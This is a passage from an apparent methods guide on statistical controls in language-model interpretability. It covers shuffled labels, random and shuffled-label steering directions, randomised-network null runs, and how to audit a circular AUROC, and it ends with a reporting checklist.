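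Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used shuffled labels to check a classifier that could very easily have given a circular result. Llama 3.3 70B received 100 mildly objectionable requests, answered 58 and replied to the other 42 with a clarifying question. The classifier was trained to predict the type of reply from the activation just before it. With 8,192 numbers per activation and only 100 examples, a classifier can fit its training data perfectly even if the labels are random. Jalal-Kamali therefore used nested cross-validation and repeated the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels. Balanced accuracy on the real labels peaked at 0.866, and from layer 16 onward it was higher than in all 200 shuffled runs.

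These runs test each of the 20 layers separately, so they don't account for picking the best layer. Correcting for this by multiplying the smallest possible p-value, 0.005, by 20 gives 0.1, which is not significant. Applying each shuffle to all layers and recording the best accuracy would account for the choice without more computing. It would probably not change the result here, since accuracy stays between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76.

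Shuffling also can't show what information a classifier uses. Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of classifier on the activations of a 1-billion-parameter model that had never produced these replies, and the classifier reached 0.72. More than half of the accuracy above chance may therefore come from the ambiguity of the requests, which any competent model would represent. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) likewise describes its shuffles as testing whether a score depends on the labels, not whether it is free of confounding.

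A shuffle test can miss two other problems. As Alve points out, it cannot correct for choices the researcher made while developing the procedure. A circular steering result can also pass the test, because its self-term averages out in the shuffled runs but remains in the real run.

### Why a random direction is a weak control

Many papers compare their vector with random directions of the same length. This comparison is worthless on the derivation prompts, because the vector was fitted to those prompts and the random directions were not. If d̄ is the average difference over the pairs, a direction u of length 1 has an average score of u·d̄, which is largest when u points along d̄, the difference-in-means direction. The difference-in-means vector therefore scores higher than every other direction on its own pairs, even if the labels are random. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically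 scores about 1/64 as high.

Comparing a steering vector with random directions on new prompts is fair, but it is a weak test because most random directions barely affect what the model writes. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, random directions changed ratings by about 0.007 on a four-point scale, while the typical significant side effect of a real vector was 0.20 to 0.25. A direction computed from shuffled labels is a stronger baseline because it is made of real differences between activations.

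In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy with a difference-in-means vector and compared its effect with that of 960 other directions, each scaled to disturb neutral text by the same amount. The difference-in-means vector shifted the log-odds of the desired answer by 4.23.

| Comparison directions | Effect exceeded by 5% of them | Number that beat the real vector | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 to it |
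|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random, within the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 8% |
| Recomputed after random label swaps | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25% |

The vector passed the first two comparisons and failed the third, with a corrected p of 0.016 against a threshold of 0.01. This failure doesn't mean the vector is noise, because all four directions that beat it were close copies of it, with cosines above 0.80. When the differences between pairs lie mostly along one line, random signs rarely cancel them completely, and rescaling the remainder to full strength recovers much of the original vector. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these cosines beside the p-value so that readers can see how much the shuffled directions differed from the original vector.

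In another case, comparison with a shuffled-label direction revealed a problem that comparison with a random direction had missed. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied models whose answers were swayed by a remark about what an expert had concluded, and looked for a direction that carried the remark into the model's later explanation. In all three repetitions, one direction outperformed a random direction matched to the spread of the activations. However, a direction fitted in the same way to shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of its effect. Eftekharizadeh also advises measuring how much each intervention changes the activations, because directions of equal length can produce changes of different sizes.

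Comparing a vector with a shuffled direction doesn't rule out every other explanation for its effect. The answer-letter vectors that Gao and colleagues studied beat random ones by 4.94 standard deviations with the original letters, but this advantage disappeared when the prompts reversed the letters' meanings. Only that change to the prompts revealed that the advantage depended on what the letters meant.

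### Shuffling explanations between features

For a feature explanation, the equivalent of shuffling labels is to give the scorer the same passages with another feature's explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* did this for 49 features, using ordinary text cut at random points. The average simulation score fell from 0.331 to 0.013 with the commercial scorer Jev, and from 0.194 to 0.019 with an open 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Nearly all of both scores therefore depended on having the right explanation.

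A large fall in score after the explanations are shuffled is less conclusive when the passages contain clues to the answer, because a wrong explanation can also mislead the scorer. The small model that the study trained on Neuronpedia's examples lost 69% of its score when the explanations were shuffled. The same kind of model had reached most of the full score when trained without any explanations, which suggests that the explanations contributed less than 69%.

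Shuffling also fails to detect when an explanation is tested on passages the explainer has already seen. In the earlier example of a sentence about parcels, hospital visits and football, another feature's explanation would do much worse on the same 20 texts, so the circular one would pass. To detect this, the researcher can pick random passages, mark random tokens as active and run them through the whole procedure as if they came from a real feature. The score should be at chance. If it is higher, either explanations are scoring well because they describe their own examples, or the passages contain clues.

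### Running the procedure on a randomised network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. Some copies had every weight matrix replaced with noise of the same mean and variance, some kept the trained token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input), and some were the model as it was before training. For each SAE, they used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to explain 100 features and to test the explanations by fuzzing.

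The AUROCs for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. They were further apart for the smallest model, and earlier work on one-layer models had found a clear difference. So the test can sometimes distinguish trained from random networks, but a high average score doesn't prove that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

This is a different fault from circularity. Many features of the random networks were active on only one or a few tokens. A random network responds to a given word in much the same way each time, so "the word 'stop'" can be an accurate explanation of one of its features and will hold on new text. The trained models' features became less tied to single tokens in later layers and the random models' features did not, but the fuzzing score doesn't measure this difference.

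Heap and colleagues also ran a control that is relevant to circularity. They kept the trained weights but gave every token a fresh random embedding each time it appeared, so the model's activity could no longer depend on which words appeared. Scores fell to near chance, which suggests that repeated passages and clues in the test items did not inflate the other scores much. They tested one family of models on one body of text and don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

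*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a formal test. The researcher runs the same analysis on B randomised networks and computes p as for shuffled labels. Twenty networks are enough for a p just below 0.05. One experiment trained classifiers to read sentiment from BERT's activations for 1,000 film-review sentences. Every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the classifiers read parts of speech instead, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. In a third experiment, the raw embeddings of place names predicted their geographical position with an R² of about 0.45. Randomised layers lowered this to about 0.38, and the last layers of the trained model did clearly better than the randomised ones.

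The paper calls passing such a test a low bar. A layer that fails may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the input words. Even if a layer passes, several incompatible explanations may fit it equally well, and more null runs won't show which one is right. Different ways of randomising a network test different things, so the paper asks researchers to report which one they used, and it exempts exploratory work that only aims to suggest hypotheses.

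Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) report two null runs with different results in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They disturbed a model's activations on one of nine sentences and trained a classifier to identify that sentence from a later activation. With shuffled labels, the classifier was right 11.3% of the time, close to the 11.1% expected by chance. A researcher worried about double dipping needs this result, because it shows that the procedure doesn't inflate accuracy by itself. In an untrained network with the labels intact, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time, so part of the signal needs no training. A researcher who claims that the model learned something needs this second comparison.

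Some randomised networks make poor controls. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) rejects random weights for its own gradient-based measure because gradients in a random network are orders of magnitude larger. Random weights also don't work for a steering test, because the network writes gibberish that nobody can rate for politeness. Randomly rotating all activations, one of the low-compute options in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, doesn't change the reading score of a difference in means, because the score consists of dot products, which rotation preserves.

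### Auditing an AUROC of 0.90

Suppose a paper reports an AUROC of 0.90 for a politeness direction, and a checker finds that the direction was computed and scored on the same 60 pairs. The noise-only formula, Φ(√(D/n)), estimates the AUROC that chance alone could produce. The paper doesn't report the effective dimension D, so the checker tries two plausible values.

| Effective dimension | AUROC with random labels | Likely AUROC on new prompts, given 0.90 on the old ones |
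|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The last column assumes that noise is spread evenly over D directions. If the two prompts in a pair share a topic, the formula overstates the effect of noise. Even so, we can't tell from the reported 0.90 whether the direction is useful.

Leaving out pairs should settle the question. If the prompts are public and the model is open, anyone can recompute the activations and score each polite text against each blunt one, using a direction computed without the pairs those two texts come from. With 60 pairs, the result can vary by about 0.05 to 0.08 by chance, so 0.83 and 0.50 are easy to tell apart. The paper should then report the new figure instead of 0.90. A result near 0.6 would leave the question open, and the researcher would have to write new pairs.

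If the researchers also used these pairs to choose among 32 layers, the best leave-out score from noise would average up to about 0.65. A score of 0.83 would still be convincing. For anything lower, the checker should shuffle the labels 1,000 times, pick the best layer each time, and count how often the best shuffled score is at least as high as the real one.

If the prompts or the model are unavailable, the analysis can't be rerun, and the claim must be limited to what the data support. "The direction detects politeness with an AUROC of 0.90" could become "On the 60 pairs used to compute it, the direction separates polite from blunt prompts with an AUROC of 0.90. Random labels could produce 0.74 to 0.90 with this many pairs, so the direction's accuracy on new prompts is unknown." Any test in the same paper that used other prompts, such as a steering experiment, still counts as evidence and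 should now be the basis for the main claim.

### What to report

- The claim, and the kinds of prompts or text it covers.
- The data behind each choice, and the number of options tried.
- Every exclusion, and whether the researcher decided on it before seeing the scores.
- The unit of the split, and the result of a search for near-duplicates across it.
- A score from data that informed no choice, with the number of independent units and an error bar.
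- A clear label on any score from derivation or tuning data.
- For each null run, what was shuffled or randomised, which steps were repeated, how many runs there were and how high they scored.
- For feature explanations, the score with shuffled explanations on the same passages.
- The prompts, the list that assigns them to each set, and the random seeds.
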